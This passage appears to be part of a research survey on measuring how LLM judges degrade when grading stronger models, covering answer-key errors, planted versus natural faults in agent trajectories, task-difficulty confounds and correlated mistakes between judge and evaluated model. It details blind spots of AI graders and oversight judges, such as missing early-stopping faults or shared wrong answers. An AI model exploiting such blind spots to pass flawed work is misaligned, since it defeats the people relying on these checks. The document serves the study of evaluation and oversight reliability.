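The larger judge's 98% accuracy with no checks is harder to interpret. The honest debater may have been very persuasive, or the right answers may have been easy to spot. In the post's example, the correct answer cites a date and a 60% loss of revenue, while the wrong answer contains no figures. Asking the judge to choose between the two answers without a debate would have shown how often it could pick the right one from the wording alone.

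## Establishing which answers are correct

An experimenter finds a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with labels, so a wrong label can make a correct verdict look like an error. The labels therefore have to come from a source more reliable than the judge. A judge that supplied its own labels would score 100% whatever its ability. If a second model of similar ability supplied them, the experimenter could not tell whether the judge or the label was wrong when they disagreed.

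The source often also has to be more reliable than the evaluated model. Suppose the source is wrong on 5% of tasks. If the evaluated model is wrong on 40% of them, nearly all of its outputs that conflict with the source's answers really are wrong. If the model is wrong on only 3%, most of the conflicts are the source's mistakes. A reliable source does not have to be intelligent, though. Running test cases can show that a program fails, and a person who plants an error in a good answer knows where it is.

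### Answer keys

An answer key lists the right answer to each task, and a program or model, the *grader*, compares each output with the key and labels it correct or incorrect. The label can be wrong because the key is wrong, because the question has no single right answer, or because the grader marks a correct answer wrong when its form differs from the key's.

All three happen often in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers review questions in their own subfields. They took the 250 questions from four benchmarks on which graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The question or reference solution was defective in 143 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a mistake in only 12. In one case, the grader rejected the model's answer of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$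 for the tension in a rope, although it equals the key's $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

Those proportions partly reflect how the reviewers chose the questions. If the answer key is wrong, correct answers are rejected every time, whereas a capable model that makes a mistake may succeed on another attempt. Wrong keys are therefore unusually common among questions with no accepted attempt. On two other benchmarks, the reviewers checked every question in their sample regardless of the model's answers, and still found defects in 30 of 50 questions on condensed matter and 21 of 56 from CritPt, a set of research-level problems. One CritPt question had no unique numerical answer because it omitted a convention that changes the energy by a factor of four.

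A grader can also misjudge most of the answers it scores. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that the scoring program for a set of tax questions deleted decimal points, which turned $259,487.13 into 25,948,713, and rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. After they fixed both faults, leaving the answers and the answer key unchanged, the number of accepted answers for each of three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

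### Omni-MATH-2

Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems, shows in more detail how answer keys and graders fail together. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the set by hand to make Omni-MATH-2. A PhD-level mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for an exact-answer grader. The tagged problems involved images, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were not usable questions. That left 4,181 clean problems.

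Five models answered them, and two judges graded the answers with the reference answer in view. The older judge, Omni-Judge, is a low-cost open model that the creators of Omni-MATH trained to grade answers. The other was GPT-5 mini.

| Evaluated model | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
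| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks third when Omni-Judge grades the answers and first when GPT-5 mini does. The two judges' scores for GPT-5 differ by only a point, yet the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers. The disagreements must have run in both directions and largely cancelled out, so similar average scores do not show that two graders produce the same labels.

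Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. They traced 14 to the dataset: 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and 3 ill-posed problems. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. (The published counts fit 81 out of 84, which leaves two of the hundred cases unattributed.)

One of the incomplete answers was to a problem asking for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists four pairs, the largest being (3, 1) and its reverse. But (9, 2) also works, because $mn-1 = 17$ divides $m^2+n^2 = 85$. GPT-5 gave a general expression that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini rejected this correct answer because it was instructed to trust the key. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for the wrong reasons.

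The 96.4% is Omni-Judge's error rate only on cases where the two judges disagreed and the dataset was not at fault. Scaling the sample up to all 338 disagreements gives about 274 Omni-Judge errors, or 6.6% of its verdicts on GPT-5's answers, plus any errors that both judges made. Even at that lower rate, Omni-Judge is a poor source of labels for a model that is right more than 80% of the time.

The same scaling suggests that about 47 problems, roughly 1% of the clean set, still had a defect after the revision. The real figure is probably higher, because if a wrong key leads both judges to reject a correct answer, they agree and the problem never reaches the mathematicians. Ballon and colleagues also left the reference answers unchanged during the cleaning.

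A group of language models, including GPT-5, helped the mathematicians with the hard cases, so GPT-5 helped judge whether its own answers were correct. This caused no error in the hard case that Ballon and colleagues publish, because the mathematicians proved that the two expressions were equal.

Both judges had the answer key, which made their job easier than that of a judge in a degradation experiment. Omni-Judge's failures are therefore better evidence of the danger of producing labels with a weak grader than of how well a weak judge would do without a key. Having the key did not help either judge recognise a bad problem. For 28 problems with missing images, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

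### Executed tests

A program can be labelled correct or incorrect by running it against test cases, without anyone reading the code. Elasky and colleagues labelled the CodeContests+ solutions this way. An ARC-AGI-2 answer can be labelled just by comparing it with the hidden grid.

Tests can be too strict, for example when they require a detail that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited a subset of the benchmark and reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too.

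Tests can also be too lenient. Xiao and Cai examined an office task in which an agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. They wrote replies with the right totals but the wrong budget verdicts, and the task's evaluator gave them full credit. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, deleted a required laboratory check from 38 correct runs by an AI agent on a medical benchmark, and the benchmark's grader accepted all 38. An experimenter who used these evaluators as ground truth would mark a judge wrong for rejecting this faulty work.

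### Exact rules

Some decisions follow from written rules, such as tax law or the conditions for receiving a benefit. A program that encodes the rules can compute the right decision for any case, including cases that an answer key could not cover.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) used such programs to test explanations of denied requests. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a denial. A language model produces the explanation that the assets are too high. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be denied because it owns the home.

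The label records whether changing the facts in an explanation could reverse the decision. Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the smallest sets of changeable facts that each keep the request denied, given what the person is asking for. An explanation that cites the changeable facts $C$ works if and only if

$$C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In the housing case, $R_1$ contains the assets and $R_2$ the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails.

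Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models across seven rule systems and gave three judge models 2,800 explanations each, all for denials that had several reasons. The judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Those ratings barely separated explanations that worked from those that did not, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Two of the judges did much better when Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

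Most of the poor result therefore came from the question the judges were asked, not from their ability. An exact label is of little use if it applies to a different question from the one the judge answered. The correctness ratings were also poor measures of correctness, since they barely tracked whether the stated reasons were true (0.54 to 0.56).

The rules were exact, but the labels also depended on a language model that read each explanation and listed the facts it cited. Arunkumar checked 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict on 95% of them. The labeling standard is also lenient, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would help. When three small models proposed the changes, only 59% to 64% of the passing explanations led to an approval.

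A program that computes the reference answers can contain mistakes. Xiao and Cai found that one tax benchmark's reference program ignored an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero, so a family that owed $703 appeared to be due a refund of $387. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 labels. In another case, a program counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer. The two errors cancelled out, so comparing the program's output with the right answer would not have revealed them.

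### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker such as Lean takes a mathematical statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The result does not depend on the proof writer's ability, so it remains reliable even for a model that outperforms every mathematician. Ansari and colleagues cite, among other AI results, a Lean proof by a system called Aristotle that resolved number 728 in a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

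The usual error is in the formal statement. A valid proof can prove something other than what the question asked. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a translation that overlooks this can make a difficult theorem trivial or false. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Someone who understands the mathematics has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

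Proof checkers are also better at labelling correct outputs than incorrect ones. A proof that fails may need only a small repair, and its claim may still be true. To label a claim as false, the experimenter needs a proof of its negation, such as a counterexample. If the judge reads an argument in ordinary prose while the checker reads a formal version, the translation could repair a gap in the original, making the label wrong for the text the judge saw.

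### Experts and stronger models

Experts can label work that no program can check, but there are few of them and each knows a narrow field. Ansari and colleagues could find reviewers for only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems. Even good experts miss flaws when they read a problem without trying to solve it. The mathematician who revised Omni-MATH had gone through every problem twice, yet three of the 100 sampled disagreements involved an ambiguity that became clear only when somebody tried to solve the problem.

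The evaluated model's answer can also mislead an expert who sees it first, which is the failure that the experiment is supposed to measure in the judge. The reviewers in the physics study had the model's response and the reference solution, but for CritPt the official solutions were unavailable, so the reviewers derived their own. Deriving a solution takes more work, but it gives a better label if the expert does it before seeing the model's answer.

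A stronger model's verdicts are a cheaper way to establish which answers are correct. GPT-5 mini was clearly a better grader than Omni-Judge, and the mathematicians found it at fault in only 12 of the 100 disagreements, 9 of which came from errors in the dataset. But the model supplying the verdicts should be stronger than the evaluated model, not just stronger than the judge, and no such model exists when the evaluated model is the best available.

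Models also share mistakes. If the evaluated model and the labelling model make the same error, the wrong answer gets a "correct" label, and a judge that rejects it is marked wrong. Voting among several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Ghafouri combined six judges and improved only slightly on the best of them because their errors largely overlapped.

### Planted errors

An experimenter can avoid labelling by starting with a correct output and damaging it. The damaged copy serves as the wrong answer and the original as a control. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) makes test items this way by corrupting numbers, deleting names or dropping sentences from good responses. The method assumes that the original was good and that the edit made it worse, but neither is certain. For example, shuffling the sentences of a list may do no harm.

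Planted errors are especially useful for evaluating an agent's *trajectory*, the sequence of actions and results that ends in a reply. A trajectory can take a long time to check by hand, and a fault in the middle may not change the reply.

#### The trajectory-judge experiment

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a written procedure for refunds. A fixed script carries out the procedure correctly. A second program changes one step in a correct run and replays the actions, so the results in the faulty run come from the simulation rather than from a guess about what would have happened. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, to go with 100 clean ones.

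The paper's main measure, *paired discrimination*, subtracts the share of clean originals that the judge flags from the share of faulty copies that it flags:

$$\Delta = \text{flag rate on faulty copies} - \text{flag rate on clean originals}.$$

Flagging a trajectory means rejecting it, so the first rate is the true-negative rate (TNR) and the second is one minus the true-positive rate (TPR). $\Delta$ therefore equals TPR + TNR − 1, calculated here on matched pairs. This is the factor by which a judge's errors shrink a true difference between two models.

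The same 14-billion-parameter model judged the trajectories in two ways. In one, it received only the customer's request and the final reply. In the other, it received every step and instructions to check each one.

| Planted fault | Number | Reply-only judge flags | Reply-only judge's Δ | Step-checking judge flags | Step-checking judge's Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four types that leave the reply unchanged | 200 | 55% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
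| Agent stops early | 50 | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise added to the reply | 50 | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged 55% of the faults in the first row, and between 34% and 76% of each type, but it detected none of them, because its input was identical to that for the clean run and it flagged the clean run just as often. The step-checking judge found all of those faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. It was much worse at noticing invented promises. It caught one wording, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three wordings once in 42 attempts. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, so its detection rate was 99% but its $\Delta$ was about zero.

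The two 14-billion-parameter set-ups differed both in their instructions and in what the judge saw, so Mohammadi later varied these separately. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply scored +0.69 on the faults in the first row. The judge needed to see the steps to detect these faults, but the instruction to check each step also affected the score.

Ghafouri used the same design with medical records, eight types of fault and six judges, and found the same overall pattern. Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect faults that left it unchanged, though they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When judges saw the whole trajectory, $\Delta$ averaged 0.75. Ghafouri also made harmless edits to some correct runs, such as adding a trailing zero to a number, to check that judges were not simply reacting to signs of editing.

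#### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than the mistakes a strong agent makes by itself. Mohammadi has some direct evidence from a language model that worked through 60 support-desk cases. A rule-based checker found that 13 of its runs were faulty, and all 13 had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted.

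That difference is too large to be due to chance, although 13 runs is a small sample and the same model was judging its own work. The model missed seven runs because the agent's own mistakes looked more like success than the planted ones did. In each of the seven, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas in the planted version it left a holding message.

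Other studies disagree on whether planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model planted contradictions in scientific papers, and all the AI review systems did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), programmers had more difficulty with bugs that contractors had inserted than with natural bugs. But a person had already caught each of those natural bugs, so the comparison leaves out the hardest ones, which people overlook.

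If the experimenter plants the same kinds of error in every model's work, the errors are no harder to see when the model is stronger. The judge's accuracy could then stay level as the capability gap widens, even if strong models' own mistakes are becoming harder to catch. Planted errors are useful for comparing judges or checking that a judge can detect a given type of fault at all, but they cannot replace natural errors on the degradation curve.

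The planting process can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which a length limit had cut short the text from one of the generating models. This created a spurious effect. A larger sample, a replication and two other checks made the effect look more convincing, because none of them tested whether the text was complete.

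One remedy is to test the same judge on both planted and natural errors. *OptArgus* (2026), a system that checks mathematical models of planning problems, uses clean examples, planted errors and the errors that 13 language models made on 484 problems. Experts labelled all 6,292 of the models' outputs. Most experimenters would need to label only a few hundred natural outputs to see whether a judge's detection rate on planted errors holds for natural ones.

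### How label errors imitate judge degradation

Natural errors bring back the problem of wrong labels, which is worst when the evaluated model is strongest. Suppose a model answers 970 of 1,000 problems correctly, and the answer key is wrong on 5% of the problems, including 5% of those 970. The grader then marks about 48 correct answers as wrong, along with the model's 30 incorrect answers. About 62% of the roughly 78 answers marked wrong are actually correct.

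This assumes that the key's mistakes are unrelated to the model's and that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key. For a key with error rate $e$ and a model that is right on a share $a$ of the problems,

$$\text{share of "wrong" answers that are right} = \frac{ea}{ea + (1-a)}.$$

As the model improves, $1-a$ shrinks towards zero while $ea$ grows slightly. The key has no more errors than before, but those errors account for a growing share of the answers labelled "wrong".

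Now suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them, so its true balanced accuracy is always 85%. With the same 5% error rate in the answer key, the experiment would produce these results:

| Evaluated model is right | Answers marked wrong, per 1,000 | Share of those that are right | Judge's apparent true-negative rate | Judge's apparent balanced accuracy |
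|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 430 | 7% | 75% | 83% |
| 80% | 240 | 17% | 68% | 79% |
| 90% | 145 | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| 97% | 78 | 62% | 37% | 63% |

The judge seems to lose nearly 20 points of balanced accuracy as the evaluated model improves. In the last row, it correctly accepts about 43 of the 48 right answers that the answer key marks wrong, and each one counts as a missed error. Balanced accuracy does not correct for this, because half of the score comes from the small group of answers marked wrong, where the mislabeled answers are concentrated.

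Real errors in the answer key probably cluster on hard problems, where models also fail more often, which would weaken the effect. A judge may also make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. It would then reject a right answer and be scored as correct, which would hide real degradation.

### Checking the labels

The first check is to re-examine cases in which the judge and the label disagree. The reviewer should see the problem and two answers in random order, one from the key and one from the evaluated model, without being told which is which or what the judge decided. Otherwise a reviewer who expects the key to be faulty may find faults that are not there. Xiao and Cai, for example, rejected one proposed correction as a false alarm after reading the source. Some cases of agreement should be reviewed in the same way, because the judge and the key can both be wrong.

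The answer key's error rate should be estimated from a random sample of problems, chosen without regard to anyone's answers, because disagreements contain a disproportionate share of the key's mistakes. If experts check 200 problems and find 10 errors in the key, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2.4% to 9%. For a model that is right 97% of the time, that interval means that 44% to 74% of the answers marked wrong could actually be right. Experiments with a strong evaluated model may therefore need a larger sample, with extra problems from the hardest tasks. Experimenters can also use the estimated error rate to repeat the calculation in the table above and see how much of an observed decline the key's errors alone could have produced.

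Researchers should also report results separately for a subset of tasks whose labels the experts have verified, and they should choose that subset before seeing how any model or judge performed. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed and dropped the defective ones. This removed failures from the model's record but kept any defective questions it had passed, so the remaining 116 of 202 questions are not a neutral sample.

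Xiao and Cai point out that correcting a key lets the experimenter rescore existing answers, but rewording a question means collecting new answers and verdicts. If the degradation curve is just as steep on the verified subset, wrong labels did not cause the decline. If it is flatter there, wrong labels caused at least part of the apparent degradation.

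## Separating the gap from task difficulty and shared errors

A judge can be less accurate on a stronger model for reasons other than the capability gap between them. The stronger model solves harder tasks, so the judge has to assess answers that are harder to check. The stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer to test the judge on and gives errors in the answer key more weight. Its mistakes are subtler and may fool a strong judge as easily as a weak one. The judge and the evaluated model may also have learned from similar data and so make the same mistakes. Switching to a stronger evaluated model can change all of these factors at once, so a drop in the judge's accuracy does not by itself show that the gap caused it.

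### How harder tasks imitate a wider gap

Giving both models the same tasks does not remove the problem. Suppose a judge grades two models on 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. On easy tasks, it accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. On hard tasks, its verdicts are random. The weaker model solves 60 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and the stronger model solves 90 easy tasks and 60 hard ones.

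| Tasks | Evaluated model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weaker | 54 of 60 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 85% |
| Easy | Stronger | 81 of 90 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 85% |
| Hard | Weaker | 5 of 10 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 50% |
| Hard | Stronger | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 50% |
| All | Weaker | 59 of 70 (84%) | 77 of 130 (59%) | 72% |
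| All | Stronger | 111 of 150 (74%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 65% |

The judge scores the same on both models within each difficulty level, but seven points lower on the stronger model over all tasks, because more of the stronger model's outputs come from hard tasks. Hard tasks account for 40% of the stronger model's right answers and 80% of its wrong answers, compared with 14% and 69% for the weaker model. To get a single figure, an experimenter can weight the two difficulty levels equally for both models, which gives the judge a score of 67.5% on each model.

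The distortion would be larger if the experimenter also gave the stronger model harder tasks, which is tempting when it already scores near the maximum on the easy ones.

### Fifteen models judging one another

*Variation in Verification* reports how much of the effect survives when the tasks are matched. Its researchers took 14 open-weight models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, and used each of the 15 both to answer problems and to judge answers. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on general knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. Every model answered every problem 64 times. If there are $n$ models and model $i$ gets $r_i$ of its 64 answers to a problem right, the problem's difficulty score is the average solve rate,

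$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i}{64}.$$

A high score therefore means an easy problem. The judges had no answer key and assessed eight answers for each model and problem, four right and four wrong where possible.

#### Difficulty and right answers

Difficulty mainly affected whether judges accepted correct answers. The true-positive rate rose steadily in all three subjects as problems became easier, while the true-negative rate showed no clear trend.

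The likely reason is that judges work out their own answer and reject any that differs from it. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up the same is 1/3, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in its own working in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer, according to another model's review of the judgments.

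Two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before giving a verdict, also became better at rejecting wrong answers as the problems got easier. Experimenters who use such judges need to match difficulty for both rates.

#### The evaluated model's strength and wrong answers

The strength of the evaluated model mainly affected whether judges caught its mistakes. To compare models, the researchers kept only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each model, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Because every model was scored on the same problems, differences in problem difficulty cannot explain the outcome.

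When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those from Qwen3-32B (its true-negative rates). Most judges accepted more than 70% of right answers matched in the same way, and the rate rose slightly for stronger models.

The 51-point fall probably overstates the effect of strength, because the judge and the stronger model are both Qwen models and may share mistakes. But nearly every judge shows a decline, including judges from other families. Errors in the answer key may add slightly to the decline, since the filter keeps every problem with a wrong key, and a stronger model's "wrong" answers to those problems are more often right.

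Weaker models more often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or fail to finish. In one problem, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the model must find the chance that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but contradicted its own list when adding them up. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, worked out the right answer of 13/18 and rejected the solution. But it accepted GPT-4o's solution, which overlooked the case in which both people pick 2 and reached 25/36 by otherwise tidy steps.

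The judge could solve this problem, so inability to solve it does not explain the second verdict. Telling the judge to solve each problem first also did not remove the general pattern.

#### The judge's own ability

Across all mathematics problems, judges with higher solve rates had higher balanced accuracy, and the relationship was nearly linear. This relationship changes when the problems are sorted by difficulty.

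| Average solve rate on the problems | Judges compared | Their solve rates | Their balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 60% and 40% | 70% for both |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B and a weaker judge | 80% and 50% | 75% and 70% |
| 90–100% | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B | Nearly 100% for both | 10 points apart |

On problems of medium difficulty, solving ability and judging accuracy correlated above 0.9. On hard problems, better solvers were hardly better judges, perhaps because even they failed too often to have a reliable answer of their own. On easy problems, solve rates were saturated, so they could not distinguish models that differed considerably as judges. A 20-point gap in solve rate can therefore lower a judge's accuracy on one set of tasks but not on another.

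On the hardest reasoning problems, judges' balanced accuracy fell below 50%. The formula from Chen and colleagues can produce such scores. If a judge never solves a three-option problem and its mistakes are random, it will reject every right answer and about half of the wrong ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 25%.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges. As the evaluated models got stronger, both judges caught fewer mistakes and the difference between them narrowed. On reasoning problems from the strongest evaluated model, both had true-negative rates below 50%, and the smaller judge's rate was higher. If only the gap between judge and evaluated model mattered, GPT-4o should have coped better with the stronger models. The result suggests that the evaluated model's strength has an effect separate from the gap, although both judges may just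 have been near a floor.

### What changes with agents

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on agents' plans for which software tools to call, with what inputs and in what order. Five models, from SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, wrote plans for 3,808 invented business tasks. Six judges scored every plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on its choice of tools, the structure of its inputs, the order of its calls and its coverage of the request. A program scored the same four aspects by comparing each plan with a verified one. Agreement is 100% minus the average distance between the judge's score and the program's.

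Each task had an easy, a medium and a hard wording. The harder wordings made the request vaguer but left the correct plan unchanged, so the experimenters varied difficulty directly rather than inferring it from solve rates. The step from medium to hard is more trustworthy than the step from easy to medium, because checks confirmed it for 93.9% of tasks, compared with 58.1%.

Agreement fell from easy to hard tasks in all 30 pairings of a judge with an evaluated model, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast when judges did not have the correct plan. On hard tasks without that plan, the six judges reached similar levels of agreement despite their very different sizes. Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling of 77–82% and attribute it mainly to task difficulty.

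The height of the ceiling depends heavily on which model wrote the plans.

| Evaluated model | Program's average score for its hard-task plans | Six judges' agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an agreement equal to the value in the middle column. On Llama-3.3-70B's plans, the real judges' agreement was no higher. Harder wordings lowered the program's score for those plans by 11.6 points, and the judges' agreement fell by 10.5 to 11.3 points, as would happen if the judges overlooked nearly all of the added flaws. Difficulty therefore lowered agreement largely by making the plans worse. Agreement measured this way rises with the quality of the work under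 review, which is also a weakness of raw accuracy.

The prompt was one possible cause of the ceiling, since it told judges that lacked the correct plan to start from full marks. Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks. Agreement rose by at most one point for Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4, and by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two smaller models. The instruction therefore explains part of the ceiling for the two smaller models but little of it for the others.

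Several different plans can be right for an agent's task, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with single answers. In one task, a customer asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual. The verified plan checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, then combines the two results. Llama-3.3-70B checked the amount first, which doesn't affect the result. The judge QwQ-32B gave it full marks for order, while the scoring program gave it 0.33 because only the last call was in the expected position. The scores differ because the reference accepts only one order, so the difference shouldn't be counted as the judge's error.

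A judge can also be good at assessing one aspect of a plan and poor at another, so experiments on agents should score each aspect separately. The judges did best on tasks that branch out from one call and worst on tasks with loops or several results to combine, so these experiments should match tasks on structure as well as difficulty. Verma and colleagues tested only plans written in one go, so their results do not cover agents that revise their plans after seeing what a tool returns.

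Averaging the six judges' scores brought no improvement over the best single judge. On the hard tasks, the panel reached 79.5% and the best single judge reached 79.8%, so the judges probably missed many of the same flaws.

### Shared mistakes

The formula from Chen and colleagues assumes that the judge and the evaluated model make their mistakes independently. To drop that assumption, let $c$ be the share of the evaluated model's failed tasks that the judge can solve, and let $s$ be the chance that the two give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, its true-negative rate is

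$$\text{TNR} = 1-(1-c)\,s.$$

With four options, random mistakes would coincide a third of the time ($s = 1/3$), so a judge that solves 40% of the failed tasks would reject 80% of the wrong answers. If $s$ were 0.6, it would reject 64%, even though neither model's solve rate had changed.

That higher value is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% expected by chance. Two models chose the same wrong option more often if they came from the same company or if either was more accurate, especially if both were accurate.

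#### Measuring similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connect this kind of similarity to judging. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), starts from how often two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its stated probabilities. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$, the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average over all questions of

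$$\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. If every question has $k$ options and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

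A CAPA of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. For example, suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence. They are both right on 68 questions and both wrong on 8. If they choose the same wrong option in all 8 cases, CAPA is 0.31. If they always choose different wrong options, it is 0.08. A measure based only on whether each answer was right or wrong would have the same value in both cases.

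Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They calculated each judge's similarity to each model from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. After adjusting for each model's accuracy, the judges still accepted more answers from models similar to them (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

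A judge's acceptance rate can rise because it accepts more correct answers, more incorrect ones, or both. Similar models share knowledge as well as mistakes, so similarity could raise the true-positive rate while lowering the true-negative rate. The study is also correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. When a key is wrong, two good models may both answer correctly and be marked as making the same mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors.

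If the trend is real, shared mistakes should do the most harm when the judge and the evaluated model are both strong. In a degradation experiment that varies the judge, those are the pairs with the smallest gaps. Shared mistakes would lower the small-gap end of the degradation curve and make the curve look flatter than it should.

#### Judging one's own family

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and distinguished between models judging their own answers, answers from their own family, and answers from other families. Among the 21 post-trained models, better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Using a judge to filter answers also helped less when the judge's own answers were more similar to the solver's.

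Self-checking may be part of the explanation, along with shared knowledge. Qwen3 models checked their own work in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a mistake remains after such a check, the same model has already missed it once.

This matters for pairings of a large and a small model from one developer, like all five in Elasky and colleagues' study. Pairing models from the same family keeps training more similar across pairings, but the judge may do worse than an equally capable judge from another developer.

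#### When the gap and the family change together

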